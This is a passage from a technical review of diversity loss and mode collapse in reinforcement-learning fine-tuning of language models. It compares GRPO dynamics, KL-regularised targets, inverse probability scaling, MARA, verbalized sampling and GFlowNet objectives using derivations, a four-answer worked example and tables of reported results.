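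A weak bonus may act too late to help. With τ = 0.01 in the example, A's lead over B would still be growing at 99% accuracy. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) calculates how strong such a bonus must be in a harder case, training without labels, where the reward is agreement with the majority of the model's own answers and so directly favours common answers. A bonus for rare answers prevents collapse in this case if its coefficient exceeds 1/log(G − 1) for groups of G samples, or 0.37 for groups of 16. This assumes the bonus is added to the reward before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If it is added after the division, the coefficient must be two to three times as large.

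### What finite samples add

Real training estimates the gradient from a small group of samples. Answer C, which has probability 0.04, is missing from 52% of groups of 16, and B is missing from 37%. A missing answer gets no reinforcement. Its logit does not change, because the advantages in a group sum to zero, but its probability usually falls as the sampled correct answers become more likely.

Despite these absences, the update averaged over many groups still points along the exact gradient, because C gets an unusually large push whenever it does appear. But sampling adds noise, which the feedback loop amplifies. In *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) trained a small softmax policy with three correct outputs that all started with the same probability. Exact gradients would have kept them equal. With GRPO, whichever output appeared more often by chance in the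 early samples came to dominate. Lochab and colleagues compare this to a Pólya urn, in which drawing a ball of one colour adds more balls of that colour.

Sampling noise can cause collapse even after accuracy reaches 100%, when the exact gradient is zero. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) proves this for the simplest policy gradient, which uses rewards of 0 and 1 without subtracting an average reward. Each update then reinforces the sampled answer at the expense of the others, even if all are correct. These updates average to zero, so the logits wander at random. But the KL divergence from an even split is a convex function of the logits, so this random movement increases it on average.

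Wang and colleagues saw the same thing in a one-layer transformer trained to find routes through a graph of 100 nodes. Training accuracy reached 100% and stayed there, but the number of distinct correct routes in 100 samples kept falling until the model gave only one route for each pair of nodes. A KL penalty preserved more routes but limited training accuracy.

GRPO avoids this last source of drift because when every answer in a group is correct, every advantage is zero. Such groups become common as accuracy rises. If each answer is correct with probability p, a group of G samples is all correct or all wrong, and so gives no signal, with probability pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) checks this formula against training logs. For groups of 16, the probability is under 1% at 70% accuracy and 85% at 99% accuracy.

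The damage to a rare answer therefore comes from groups that contain both correct and wrong samples but miss the rare one. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, give the probability of such a group as

(1 − τ)ᴺ − (μ − τ)ᴺ − (1 − μ)ᴺ

where N is the group size, μ is the chance of any correct answer and τ here is the chance of the rare one. For answer C, it is 40% with groups of 2, 70% with groups of 6, 52% with groups of 16 and 7% with groups of 64. Very small groups often give no signal at all, and very large ones usually contain C.

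Plyusov and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation with 128,000 possible actions, of which 10,000 were correct. Total accuracy rose at every group size. They also measured how much of the correct actions' initial probability belonged to actions whose probability had not fallen by the end of training. Most of it did when groups were small or very large, but not when they were intermediate in size. In a language model trained with GRPO, groups of 8 gave a higher pass@1 than groups of 2 on a mathematics competition, but a lower pass@256.

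Their remedy multiplies a group's advantages by a power of its failure rate, so easy prompts count for less. With groups of 8, this raised a seven-billion-parameter model's average pass@256 on mathematics from 64.1% to 70.3%. For a single prompt, however, the weight changes only how fast the policy moves along its average path. The benefit therefore probably comes from stopping earlier on prompts the model has mastered, before the slow late stage of collapse.

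Lochab and colleagues call the loss of an answer irreversible once its probability is far below one over the group size. In principle the answer can still reappear. At 99.9% accuracy in the table, C would appear in about one in nineteen groups of 16. But real training runs visit each prompt only a few times. d'Aliberti and colleagues made eight passes with groups of 16, which gives 128 samples per prompt. An answer as rare as C would be missing from all 128 samples 64% of the time.

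d'Aliberti and colleagues also measured the collapse on puzzles whose checker identifies which solution a model has found. Their measure of diversity is the chance that two correct answers to the same puzzle differ. It fell in 14 of 15 comparisons when they trained a three-billion-parameter model with three algorithms on five kinds of puzzle. In a separate set of runs it ended at 0.004 with groups of 16 and 0.008 with groups of 24, so moderately larger groups barely helped.

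Storing one example of each solution found, and training on all the stored examples equally, raised diversity to 0.37. This fits the sampling account, since a stored solution can be reinforced without being sampled again. But storing only the first solution to each puzzle also raised diversity, to 0.22. Training repeatedly on one solution should narrow the policy on that puzzle, so some of the benefit must come through parameters shared between puzzles, and none of these models include shared parameters.

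### Two goals, 35 paths and 7

To isolate the feedback loop, Sinha and colleagues trained a policy with GRPO and an entropy bonus on the small grid described earlier, which has 35 paths to one goal and 7 to the other. The policy found both goals early in training, so exploration had not failed, but by the end nearly all its samples went to the goal with 35 paths. With their corrected reward, the policy reached the two goals about equally often throughout training.

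The result supports the claim that collapse can occur without a failure to discover alternatives. It does not follow directly from the theorem, which gives each outcome its own logit. If each of the 42 paths had its own logit and all started equally likely, exact gradient updates would keep them equally likely, and the ratio between the goals would stay at five to one. The grid policy instead chooses one step at a time, and different paths share steps, so reinforcing one path to a goal can make other paths to it more likely.

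The entropy bonus complicates the comparison because entropy over whole paths is highest when all 42 are equally likely, which would send 83% of samples to the first goal. The bonus therefore favours the goal with more paths, although it can't account for a share near 100%. The corrected reward balances how often the policy reaches each goal but not how often it takes each path, and the policy still used only a few of the paths to each goal.

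### Inverse probability scaling

The correction divides each outcome's reward by the probability that the current policy gives it:

r̃(o) = r(o) / p(o)

Training treats the p(o) in the denominator as a fixed number when it computes the gradient. This detail is essential, because the average of r̃ under the policy is Σ p(o) r(o)/p(o) = Σ r(o), a constant that no change of policy can improve. With the denominator fixed, the gradient is

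Σ p(o) × (r(o)/p(o)) × ∇log p(o) = Σ r(o) ∇log p(o)

The factor p(o) that caused the feedback has cancelled, leaving the gradient of Σ r(o) log p(o), which is the supervised objective with each outcome weighted by its reward. This objective is largest when probabilities are proportional to reward, p(o) = r(o)/R, where R is the sum of all rewards. Maximising it is equivalent to minimising forward KL from that distribution.

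The logits now change at the rate rᵢ − pᵢR. In the four-answer example R is 3, and the rates are −0.80 for A, 0.82 for B, 0.88 for C and −0.90 for D. A's logit falls even though A is correct, because its probability is above its share of one third. For two answers with equal reward, the log-ratio changes at the rate −(pᵢ − pⱼ)R, so the ratio of their probabilities always moves toward one. Sinha and colleagues prove that the policy converges to the reward-proportional distribution from any starting point.

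With rewards of 0 and 1, this does not reduce accuracy at the optimum. With graded rewards it does, because worse answers keep some of the probability. If D earned 0.5 instead of 0, the target distribution would give it one seventh of the probability, and the expected return would be 0.93 instead of 1. The method therefore replaces the objective of reward maximisation as well as repairing its dynamics.

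### Estimating an outcome's frequency

The probability of an outcome is hard to compute when many trajectories lead to it, so the practical version, IPS-GRPO, uses the outcome's frequency in the group instead, with a floor ε to prevent very large weights. Suppose a group of 16 contains ten As, one B and five Ds. The scaled rewards are 1.6 for each A, 16 for B and 0 for each D, so A and B receive the same total. After GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are −0.11 for each A, 3.80 for B and −0.54 for each D, so the update is dominated by a single B that happened to be drawn.

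Estimating probabilities from group frequencies also gives the rarest outcomes too little credit. An outcome receives its full share of reward in groups where it appears and nothing in the others, so on average its share is scaled by its chance of appearing. For C in groups of 16, that chance is 48%, which is still far better than under plain GRPO. But when an outcome's probability is much smaller than 1/G, its chance of appearing is roughly G times that probability, so its average credit is again roughly proportional to its probability and the earlier feedback returns. *MIPS* (2026) identifies this as the method's main weakness in large outcome spaces. When a rare outcome appears, it typically appears only once, so its estimated frequency is 1/G whatever its true probability. *MIPS* therefore estimates each outcome's probability without counting repeats in the group.

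Sinha and colleagues tested the group size and the floor on the causal-graph puzzles, where plain GRPO recovered 16% of the solutions.

| Group size | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17.6% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| 8 | 27.5% | 27.5% | 42.0% |
| 16 | 41.0% | 33.1% | 43.9% |
| 32 | 32.1% | 35.3% | 25.6% |
| 64 | 36.5% | 39.1% | 42.2% |

The smallest possible frequency in a group is 1/G, so a floor of 0.01 never takes effect in these runs, and the first column shows the method without clipping. Groups of 4 gain almost nothing over GRPO, as their coarse frequency estimates would suggest. Results for larger groups are erratic. Sinha and colleagues see a trade-off between group size, which improves the estimate, and clipping, which adds stability but also bias. With ε = 0.2, however, recovery falls from 43.9% to 25.6% and then rises to 42.2% as the groups grow. Anyone using the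 method would have to tune both the group size and the floor for each task.

The method also depends on recognising when two outputs are the same outcome. For the puzzles, the program compared graphs by a hash of their structure and reduced logical expressions to a standard form, but there is no such test for free text. If the program treats every distinct text as a separate outcome, each one appears once, so all the rewards are multiplied by the same factor. GRPO's normalisation removes that factor, which makes IPS-GRPO identical to GRPO. If the program compares only final answers, a mathematics problem with one correct answer has one rewarded outcome, and the correction does nothing to preserve different methods of solving it.

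PPO presents a separate difficulty because it computes advantages using a learned value function rather than counts of outcomes in a group. Sinha and colleagues leave the extension to such algorithms as an open problem.

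## The case that regularised training aims at a narrow target

Sinha and colleagues attribute collapse to how training proceeds, while GX-Chen and colleagues, in a paper that appeared in October 2025 and then at ICLR 2026, attribute it to the distribution that training aims at. They argue that maximising reward with a KL penalty already amounts to matching a distribution, often a narrow one. If so, more exploration or a better optimiser would only bring the policy closer to that narrow distribution.

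### Deriving the target

The regularised objective is the average, over the policy's own outputs, of r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)). Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), both terms fit inside one logarithm:

J(π) − β KL(π ‖ π₀) = −β Σ π(y) log [ π(y) / (π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)) ]

Dividing the weights π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) by their sum, Z, gives the target distribution:

G(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective then becomes

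−β KL(π ‖ G) + β log Z

Z does not depend on the policy, so the objective is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when π equals G. Any change that raises the objective also brings the policy closer to G in reverse KL. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier and describes the result as the base policy "exponentially tilted" by the reward.

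*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) had already interpreted this formula as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and G as the posterior. A small β corresponds to strong evidence. The mathematics is older, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) traces it to work that treats control problems as inference.

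Korbak and colleagues used the formula to defend the penalty. They argued that without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring outputs, even if exploration is perfect and the reward captures exactly what people want. The penalty makes the shape of the distribution part of the objective, which in their view explains why fine-tuned models stay fluent and varied. GX-Chen and colleagues started from the same formula but were more pessimistic, because G can be almost as concentrated as the unpenalised optimum.

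The Bayesian reading also separates two ways fine-tuning can fail. Developers may choose the wrong target, or training may approximate the right one badly. Korbak and colleagues conceded that their account gave little guidance on settings such as β. GX-Chen and colleagues mainly add an analysis of the target at the settings developers use.

### What the target looks like

Z is the same for every output, so it cancels when one compares two of them:

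log [G(y₁)/G(y₂)] = log [π₀(y₁)/π₀(y₂)] + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β

If the rewards are equal, the second term is zero at every β, and the two outputs keep the proportions they had under the reference model. Weakening the penalty therefore doesn't make a rare correct answer more likely relative to a common one. In the four-answer example, any small β gives a target of about 0.857 for A, 0.086 for B, 0.057 for C and 0 for D, the same proportions that filtering out wrong answers would give. Ten draws from this target contain 2.04 distinct correct answers on average, compared with 2.95 for an even split among A, B and C.

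But ten draws from the reference model contain only 1.80, because some of them are wrong. With equal rewards, the target keeps the reference model's imbalance without adding to it, and covers slightly more than the reference model. "Designed to mode collapse" is too strong a description of this case unless the reference model was already close to collapse. When training leaves correct answers less varied than they were at the start, something other than the target must be the cause.

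The argument is much stronger when rewards differ. If two outputs are equally likely under the reference model but their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001 the higher-reward output is e¹⁰⁰ (more than 2.6 × 10⁴³) times as likely under the target. A reward model trained on human preferences almost never gives two good answers exactly the same score, so at this β the target is effectively a single answer or a group of near-identical ones.

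The two terms can also favour different answers. The table shows the target in the four-answer example if B's reward is 1.01 instead of 1.

| β | A | B | C | D | Distinct correct answers in ten draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.740 | 0.075 | 0.049 | 0.136 | 1.94 |
| 0.1 | 0.849 | 0.094 | 0.057 | 0.000 | 2.07 |
| 0.01 | 0.747 | 0.203 | 0.050 | 0.000 | 2.30 |
| 0.0043 | 0.484 | 0.484 | 0.032 | 0.000 | 2.28 |
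| 0.001 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.00 |

Coverage improves as β falls, and then disappears. A and B are equally likely at exactly one value:

β = (r(B) − r(A)) / (log π₀(A) − log π₀(B)) = 0.01/2.30 ≈ 0.0043

At that value of β, C is still 15 times less likely than A, although the two have the same reward. With many modes, a single β will make them all equally likely only by coincidence.

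GX-Chen and colleagues tested this prediction on a toy policy that chooses among 100 tokens. Two groups of tokens had rewards of 0.75 and 1.0, and log-probabilities of about −4.05 and −5.95 under the reference. By the formula, the favoured group should switch at β = 0.132. After training, the policy gave more probability to the likelier group at β = 0.15 and to the higher-reward group at β = 0.10. However, the toy policy started out uniform, whereas a language model fine-tuned from its own reference would start with more probability on the likelier group.

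GRPO makes the target sharper than the stated β would on its own. It divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards but does not rescale the KL term, which has the same effect on the target as multiplying β by that standard deviation. For rewards between 0 and 1, the standard deviation is at most about 0.5, so the effective β is at most about half the stated one, and it shrinks further as the rewards in a group become more alike.

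### Whether training reaches the target

The analysis so far describes a policy that has finished training. To see where real training ends, GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, for a random integer, either 1 or 2. A valid answer in the required format received a reward of 1, and anything else received 0. They trained with several values of β and several random seeds. All but one of the runs with the ordinary objective ended with the model giving only one of the numbers. In most of them it was 1, which the model had favoured from the start.

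They present this as an illustration of the theory, but it only partly fits. The two numbers earn the same reward, so the target keeps the untrained model's ratio between them. Unless the untrained model almost never wrote 2, a policy that always writes 1 is more concentrated than the target. The runs that settled on 2 moved away from the target, which never gives the less likely of two equally rewarded answers the higher probability. The feedback loop and sampling noise that Sinha, Lochab and their colleagues describe explain these runs better.

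The KL penalty should in principle correct such an overshoot, but at common settings it is very weak. When exact gradient ascent has brought the four-answer policy to 99% accuracy, A is 59 times as likely as B, and the reward term is still increasing the log-ratio of A to B at a rate of 0.0095. A KL penalty with β = 0.001 reduces it at a rate of 0.0001, and even one with β = 0.04 reduces it at only 0.0044, so A's lead continues to grow. The penalty would eventually outweigh the reward term as accuracy approaches its maximum, but a normal training run stops long before then.

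This fits the view of Sinha and colleagues that the penalty only slows collapse. They argue that with their inverse-probability reward, β simply sets how far the policy moves from the reference model toward reward-proportional sampling. Their account is compatible with that of GX-Chen and colleagues. With tied rewards, the target keeps a ratio of 10 between A and B, but training can pass through far more lopsided policies and stop there. With unequal rewards and a small β, the target is lopsided too.

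Collapse is harder for the target account to explain when training has no penalty. Lochab and colleagues set the penalty weight β to zero in all their experiments and still observed collapse. With β at zero, every policy that gives only correct answers is optimal, so the target doesn't determine which of these policies training finds.

D'Aliberti and colleagues show that a strong penalty does hold the policy near its target. They trained a half-billion-parameter model on three kinds of puzzle, with β between 0.001 and 0.3. On one kind, PantryPlan, two correct answers from the untrained model differed 91% of the time. The target should preserve that figure, and after training with β = 0.3 it was 93%. That model also solved 82.5% of puzzles within eight attempts, compared with 79.7% for a model trained by replaying stored solutions.

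On MathIR, a second kind of puzzle, the model solved only 20.7% of puzzles in eight attempts with the same β, against 81.6% with replay. The formula may explain the gap. With rewards of 0 and 1, the target multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β), which is only 28 at β = 0.3. If a model starts with 1% accuracy on a puzzle, its target accuracy is 22%. A strong penalty is therefore practical only where the reference model is already both varied and fairly accurate.

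Earlier experience with preference-based training also suggests that the explicit penalty matters less than the formula implies. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reported that such penalties often changed little compared with stopping training at a chosen distance from the reference model. One reason is that PPO already limits the size of each step. If training stops early, the policy has not reached G, so the shape of G is only limited evidence of the policy's diversity.

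### MARA

If the target is the problem, one can choose a better one. GX-Chen and colleagues take the condition under which two outputs are equally likely and adjust the rewards so that every good output meets it. They call the method mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA). Each training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of outputs from the current policy and compute their rewards.
2. Among the outputs whose reward is at least a threshold τ, find the one with the highest probability under the reference model. This output, z, is the anchor.
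3. Leave the reward of every output below the threshold unchanged.
4. Replace the reward of every output y at or above the threshold with r(z) + β(log π₀(z) − log π₀(y)).
5. Update the policy as usual with the new rewards, keeping the KL penalty.

Substituting the new reward from step 4 into the formula for the target shows why this works:

π₀(y) × exp(r(z)/β) × π₀(z)/π₀(y) = π₀(z) exp(r(z)/β)

Above the threshold, an output's reference probability cancels, so every such output has the same weight as the anchor. Below the threshold, an output's weight in the target depends on its reference probability and its original reward.

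In the four-answer example with τ = 1, the anchor is A. At β = 0.04, A's reward is still 1, while B's is 1.092 and C's is 1.108, and the target gives each of the three a probability of one third. At β = 0.001, the bonuses for B and C are only 0.0023 and 0.0027, because a weaker penalty leaves less of the reference model's preference to cancel.

An equivalent version of MARA gives every good output both the anchor's reward and the anchor's reference probability. Training then reinforces r(z) − β log(π(y)/π₀(z)), which is larger for outputs that the policy currently produces less often. MARA therefore behaves like an entropy bonus restricted to good outputs. It does not need a classifier or an embedding model to judge whether two outputs differ.

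MARA changes the final policy more than the early updates. With exact gradients and β = 0.04, the four logits in the example initially change at rates of 0.174, 0.023, 0.016 and −0.213. A's logit still rises fastest, and B's probability still falls at first. The correction matters only once accuracy is high, and it is proportional to β, so a very small β will correct the imbalance slowly.

MARA's target gives equal probability to every text that scores above a threshold, rather than to every distinct answer. If answer A has a thousand acceptable wordings and answer B has ten, a policy that makes all 1,010 texts equally likely gives answer A about 99% of the time. When rewards are graded, the target also gives an output that barely passes the same probability as the best one available. If the reward model mistakenly gives a high score to a strange text, MARA adds a bonus because the text is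 unlikely under the reference model.

### MARA on language models

The choice between 1 and 2 suits MARA well because each answer can be worded in only a few ways. Many of the MARA runs learned to give the two numbers about equally often while still following the format. GX-Chen and colleagues compared checkpoints from throughout training and found that MARA matched the ordinary objective on correctness and had higher entropy among valid answers.

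A second test used open-ended requests, for which no automatic check exists. The team trained Qwen3-1.7B on about 10,000 English prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and scored the answers with a reward model. The threshold τ was an upper percentile of the rewards in each batch. MARA ran on top of RLOO, an algorithm that compares each sample's reward with the average reward of the other samples for the same prompt. For the evaluation, the trained model gave ten answers to each prompt in a curated part of NoveltyBench, and a different, larger reward model scored them.

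| Model | Training reward | Held-out reward | Word-sequence diversity | Embedding diversity | Distinct answers in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL penalty | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL penalty | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

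Embedding diversity fell in all four trained models, and it was lowest for the version of MARA that the theory covers most directly, the one with the reverse KL penalty. This result alone is only weak evidence against the method, because embedding diversity here is mean pairwise distance, which Su and colleagues found to be one of the weaker measures. However, the gains on the other measures are modest. The counts of distinct answers have standard errors of about 0.25, so the reverse version's lead over RLOO is well within the noise, while the forward version's lead is about two standard errors.

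The test also left little room for improvement, because GRPO and RLOO, which use the ordinary objective, reduced the number of distinct answers by less than 0.15. MARA's higher score from a reward model not used in training may be more interesting, since it suggests less overfitting to the training reward. GX-Chen and colleagues also tried MARA on a molecule generator, where it found somewhat more high-scoring molecules for the same number of reward evaluations.

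### A taste for typical text

When rewards are tied, the target keeps the reference model's proportions. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that human preferences break such ties in favour of whatever is already common. Psychologists have long found that people like familiar things and trust text that is easy to process. If the people who rate answers share these tendencies, even an accurate reward model trained on their ratings will learn them.

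The paper represents the effect with an extra term in the reward:

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π₀(y)

Here r_true is the real quality of the answer, and the reference model's log-probability stands in for how typical the text is. Substituting this reward into the target gives

G(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r_true(y)/β) × exp(α log π₀(y)/β) = π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β)

Any positive α raises the reference probabilities to a power above 1, which shifts probability from rare answers to common ones. If α equals β, the power is 2, and A becomes 100 times as likely as B, rather than 10 times. Ten draws would then contain 1.14 distinct correct answers on average, down from 2.04. Unlike a verifiable reward, a biased preference reward therefore makes the target narrower than the reference model, even among equally good answers.

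*Verbalized Sampling* estimates α from 6,874 pairs of answers in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and helpfulness. The two answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. A regression used the difference in their log-probabilities under a pretrained model to predict which answer was rated more helpful. The estimated α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the pretrained model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. Moving from one standard deviation below the mean difference to one above it raised an answer's chance of being rated more helpful by 17 to 19 percentage points.

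These values cannot go straight into the exponent, because the regression used the average log-probability per token, whereas π₀(y) in the target is the probability of the whole text. For an answer of n tokens, the exponent is 1 + α/(nβ). With α = 0.57 and β = 0.04, leaving out n would give an exponent of about 15, but the correct figure for a 200-token answer is 1.07. The bias then has very little effect, as a probability ratio of 10 between two answers becomes about 12. Under a weaker penalty of β = 0.001, the exponent is 3.85 and the bias matters a great deal, raising the same ratio to about 7,000.

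The estimate may also include real differences in quality. One of two equally correct answers can be clearer or better organised, and a pretrained model may assign a higher probability to the better-written one. The paper's second check is more exposed to this problem. On four preference datasets, five pretrained models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in 52% to 62% of pairs, but those pairs were not matched for correctness, and GPT-4 supplied the ratings in one dataset.

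*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that collecting more preference data would not remove the bias, because even a perfectly estimated reward would contain it. An entropy bonus could offset the bias. With a bonus of weight η, the exponent on the reference probabilities becomes (β + α)/(β + η), where α is measured per whole text, so setting η equal to α would restore the original proportions. The bonus would also weaken the pressure toward quality, since the true reward is then divided by β + η instead of β.

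The paper calls this bias a fundamental cause of mode collapse, but it can't be the only one. Models also lose variety when the reward is an automatic check that involves no human taste, and Karouzos and colleagues found that much of the loss in the Olmo models came before any training on preferences. The change also isn't always in the same direction. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that models can be more varied than the human data they should match, depending on the model and dataset.

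### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues' remedy requires no training. The user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of a single joke. They reason that a collapsed model gives its most likely response to any prompt. When the prompt requests one joke, that response is a stereotyped joke, but when it requests five, the response is a set of jokes that may resemble the distribution the model learned in pretraining. Their proof that this can recover the pretrained distribution assumes that the model can state the probabilities accurately.

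They tested several models from 2025, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, with 30 outputs per prompt. The table gives mean embedding distance scaled to 100, with a judge model's quality score in brackets.

| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One response | 11.4 (61.9) | 22.2 (59.3) | 30.0 (84.0) |
| Five responses | 18.3 (61.2) | 29.6 (56.9) | 58.8 (82.8) |
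| Five responses with probabilities | 21.9 (61.0) | 34.7 (56.5) | 62.5 (82.8) |

Diversity rose by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1, with a small drop in quality, and larger models gained more than smaller ones. Human raters also saw more variety. On a scale from 1 to 4, they rated the variety of jokes at 1.83 when the jokes were requested singly, 2.93 when requested as lists, and 3.01 when requested as lists with probabilities.

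Most of the gain comes from asking for a list, which accounts for about 60% of the improvement for stories, two thirds for poems and nearly 90% for jokes. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no dependable benefit from the probabilities. When asked to list up to 100 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the answers with a plain request for all of them and 77.6% with the original verbalised prompt. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model covered 92.4% and 89.3% respectively. A model that repeats one answer when asked for one can therefore often produce most of the others when simply asked for all of them.

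## The case for sampling in proportion to reward

Inverse probability scaling and MARA adjust the reward so that an ordinary training algorithm ends at a more even distribution. GFlowNets instead train the model directly toward a target distribution. Their training loss is zero when the model produces every object with probability proportional to its reward, so objects with equal reward are equally likely, and an object with half the reward appears half as often.

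### Flow through partial objects

*Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (Bengio, Jain and colleagues, 2021) introduced GFlowNets for drug discovery, with the aim of sampling many different high-scoring molecules. Chemists test candidate molecules in a few rounds of large batches. They choose each batch using a reward that is a cheaper substitute for later tests, such as a predicted strength of binding to a protein. If the prediction is wrong about the top-scoring molecule, a batch of near-copies of it wastes a whole round.

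The model builds a molecule one block at a time and can add the same blocks in different orders, so many trajectories may lead to one molecule. If a method makes each trajectory's probability proportional to reward, a molecule with n trajectories is n times as likely as an equally rewarded molecule with one. *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments* (Deleu, Nouri and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with three molecules, one with two trajectories and two with one each. If all three earn the same reward, each should have a probability of 1/3, but equally likely trajectories give the first 1/2 and the others 1/4 each. The distortion grows with molecule size because larger molecules can be built in many more orders.

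A GFlowNet corrects for this by assigning a flow to every step, like water running through branching pipes. A finished object x drains an amount R(x), its reward. At every partial object the inflow must equal the outflow, so the flow out of the empty starting object is Z, the sum of all rewards. The policy takes each step with a probability equal to that step's share of the outflow:

P(s → s′) = F(s → s′) / F(s)

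In the example, Z is 3, and each of the two possible first steps can carry a flow of 1.5. From each half-built molecule, a flow of 1 goes to the finished molecule that only it can reach, and 0.5 goes to the shared one. Each finished molecule then has a probability of 1/3.

Bengio and colleagues prove the general case by induction. The policy visits the empty object with probability 1, which is F(s₀)/Z. If it visits every predecessor s of an object s′ with probability F(s)/Z, it reaches s′ with probability

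Σ (F(s)/Z) × (F(s → s′)/F(s)) = Σ F(s → s′)/Z = F(s′)/Z

For a finished object this is R(x)/Z, however many trajectories lead to it.

In practice, a neural network estimates the flows, and training minimizes the squared difference between the logarithms of inflow and outflow at each partial object the model visits. In a space of about 10¹⁶ molecules, the GFlowNet's thousand best had an average pairwise similarity of 0.44, compared with 0.62 for PPO's and 0.59 for those of MARS, a method that searches by repeated small edits.

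### Trajectory balance

The original loss compares flows one step at a time, so news of a good finished object needs many updates to reach the first choices that led to it. Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, replaced it with a single condition on a whole trajectory τ that ends in object x:

Z × P_F(τ) = R(x) × P_B(τ | x)

P_F(τ) is the probability that the policy follows the trajectory. P_B is a backward policy, which splits each object's reward among the trajectories that lead to it. The trajectory balance loss is the squared logarithm of the ratio between the equation's two sides. It provides a training signal for every step at once, but its gradient is noisier because it depends on a whole sampled trajectory.

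A language model that writes from left to right can produce a given text in only one way, so P_B is always 1. The loss for a text y is then

L(y) = (log Z + log π(y | x) − log R(y))²

If this is zero for every text, π(y | x) equals R(y)/Z, and since probabilities sum to 1, Z must be the sum of the rewards. Training can avoid computing that sum by learning log Z as an extra parameter for each prompt, or by estimating it from a batch, as Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025) do in *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony*. The batch estimate is the average of log R(y) − log π(y | x) over several samples for one prompt. This works because, at the solution, that difference equals log Z for every sample.

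The logarithm rules out a reward of exactly 0. One fix is to give wrong answers a small positive reward, and another is to set R(y) = exp(r(x, y)/β). Most work on language models also multiplies by the reference model's probability, so that R(y) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β). The loss becomes

L(y) = (log Z + log [π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] − r(x, y)/β)²

The table solves these versions for the four-answer example, in which only D is wrong.

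| R(y) | β | A | B | C | D | Distinct correct answers in ten draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r, with 0.01 for D | – | 0.332 | 0.332 | 0.332 | 0.003 | 2.95 |
| exp(r/β) | 1 | 0.297 | 0.297 | 0.297 | 0.109 | 2.91 |
| exp(r/β) | 0.2 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.002 | 2.95 |
| π₀ exp(r/β) | 1 | 0.740 | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.136 | 1.93 |
| π₀ exp(r/β) | 0.2 | 0.855 | 0.085 | 0.057 | 0.003 | 2.03 |

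### Two targets under one name

Only the versions without the reference model make equally good answers equally likely. The version with the reference model has the same target as reward maximisation under a KL penalty. This target is the distribution G that GX-Chen and colleagues criticise, and under it A stays ten times as likely as B at every β. A GFlowNet that includes the reference model therefore has no more varied a target than PPO or GRPO with the same penalty.

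Descriptions of the method often leave this difference unclear. For example, *GFlowRL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) first defines the target as exp(r/β) alone, but its loss includes the reference model, so the solution to that loss does too.

In the random-integer experiment of Hu and colleagues, GFlowNet training corrected a skew in GPT-J's answers, but PPO did not. The GFlowNet target did not include the reference model. The reward for each integer was its probability under the uniform distribution, so zero loss required equal probabilities. If the reward had included GPT-J's own probabilities, zero loss would have preserved the skew among valid integers. With the original reward, PPO with an entropy bonus would also have had a uniform optimum among valid integers. The experiment is therefore a good demonstration of what changing the target can do, but it provides little evidence that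 one training loss is better than another.

Longer texts are hard to sample well without the reference model. A reward that checks only the final answer is the same for a clear derivation as for a string of random tokens followed by the right number. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each extra random token multiplies the number of such strings by 50,000. A policy that gave all rewarded texts equal probability would therefore almost always produce nonsense of the maximum permitted length. The reference model makes those strings extremely unlikely, but the policy also inherits its relative probabilities for good answers.

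Like MARA's target, these two targets do not balance final answers that have different numbers of derivations, because trajectory balance counts each complete text as a separate object. The backward policy solves the same problem for molecules. To use it here, one would have to treat the answer as the object and the derivation as the trajectory, and specify how to split each answer's reward among its derivations.

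### Learning from samples the policy did not produce

At the solution, the loss is zero for every text, whatever its source, so training can use samples from an older copy of the policy, a copy at a higher temperature, a store of past successes or a human author. This is called off-policy training. An ordinary policy gradient averages over the current policy's own samples. Using samples from another source requires multiplying each one by the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under that source. These ratios, called importance weights, vary greatly when the two distributions differ, which makes the gradient very noisy.

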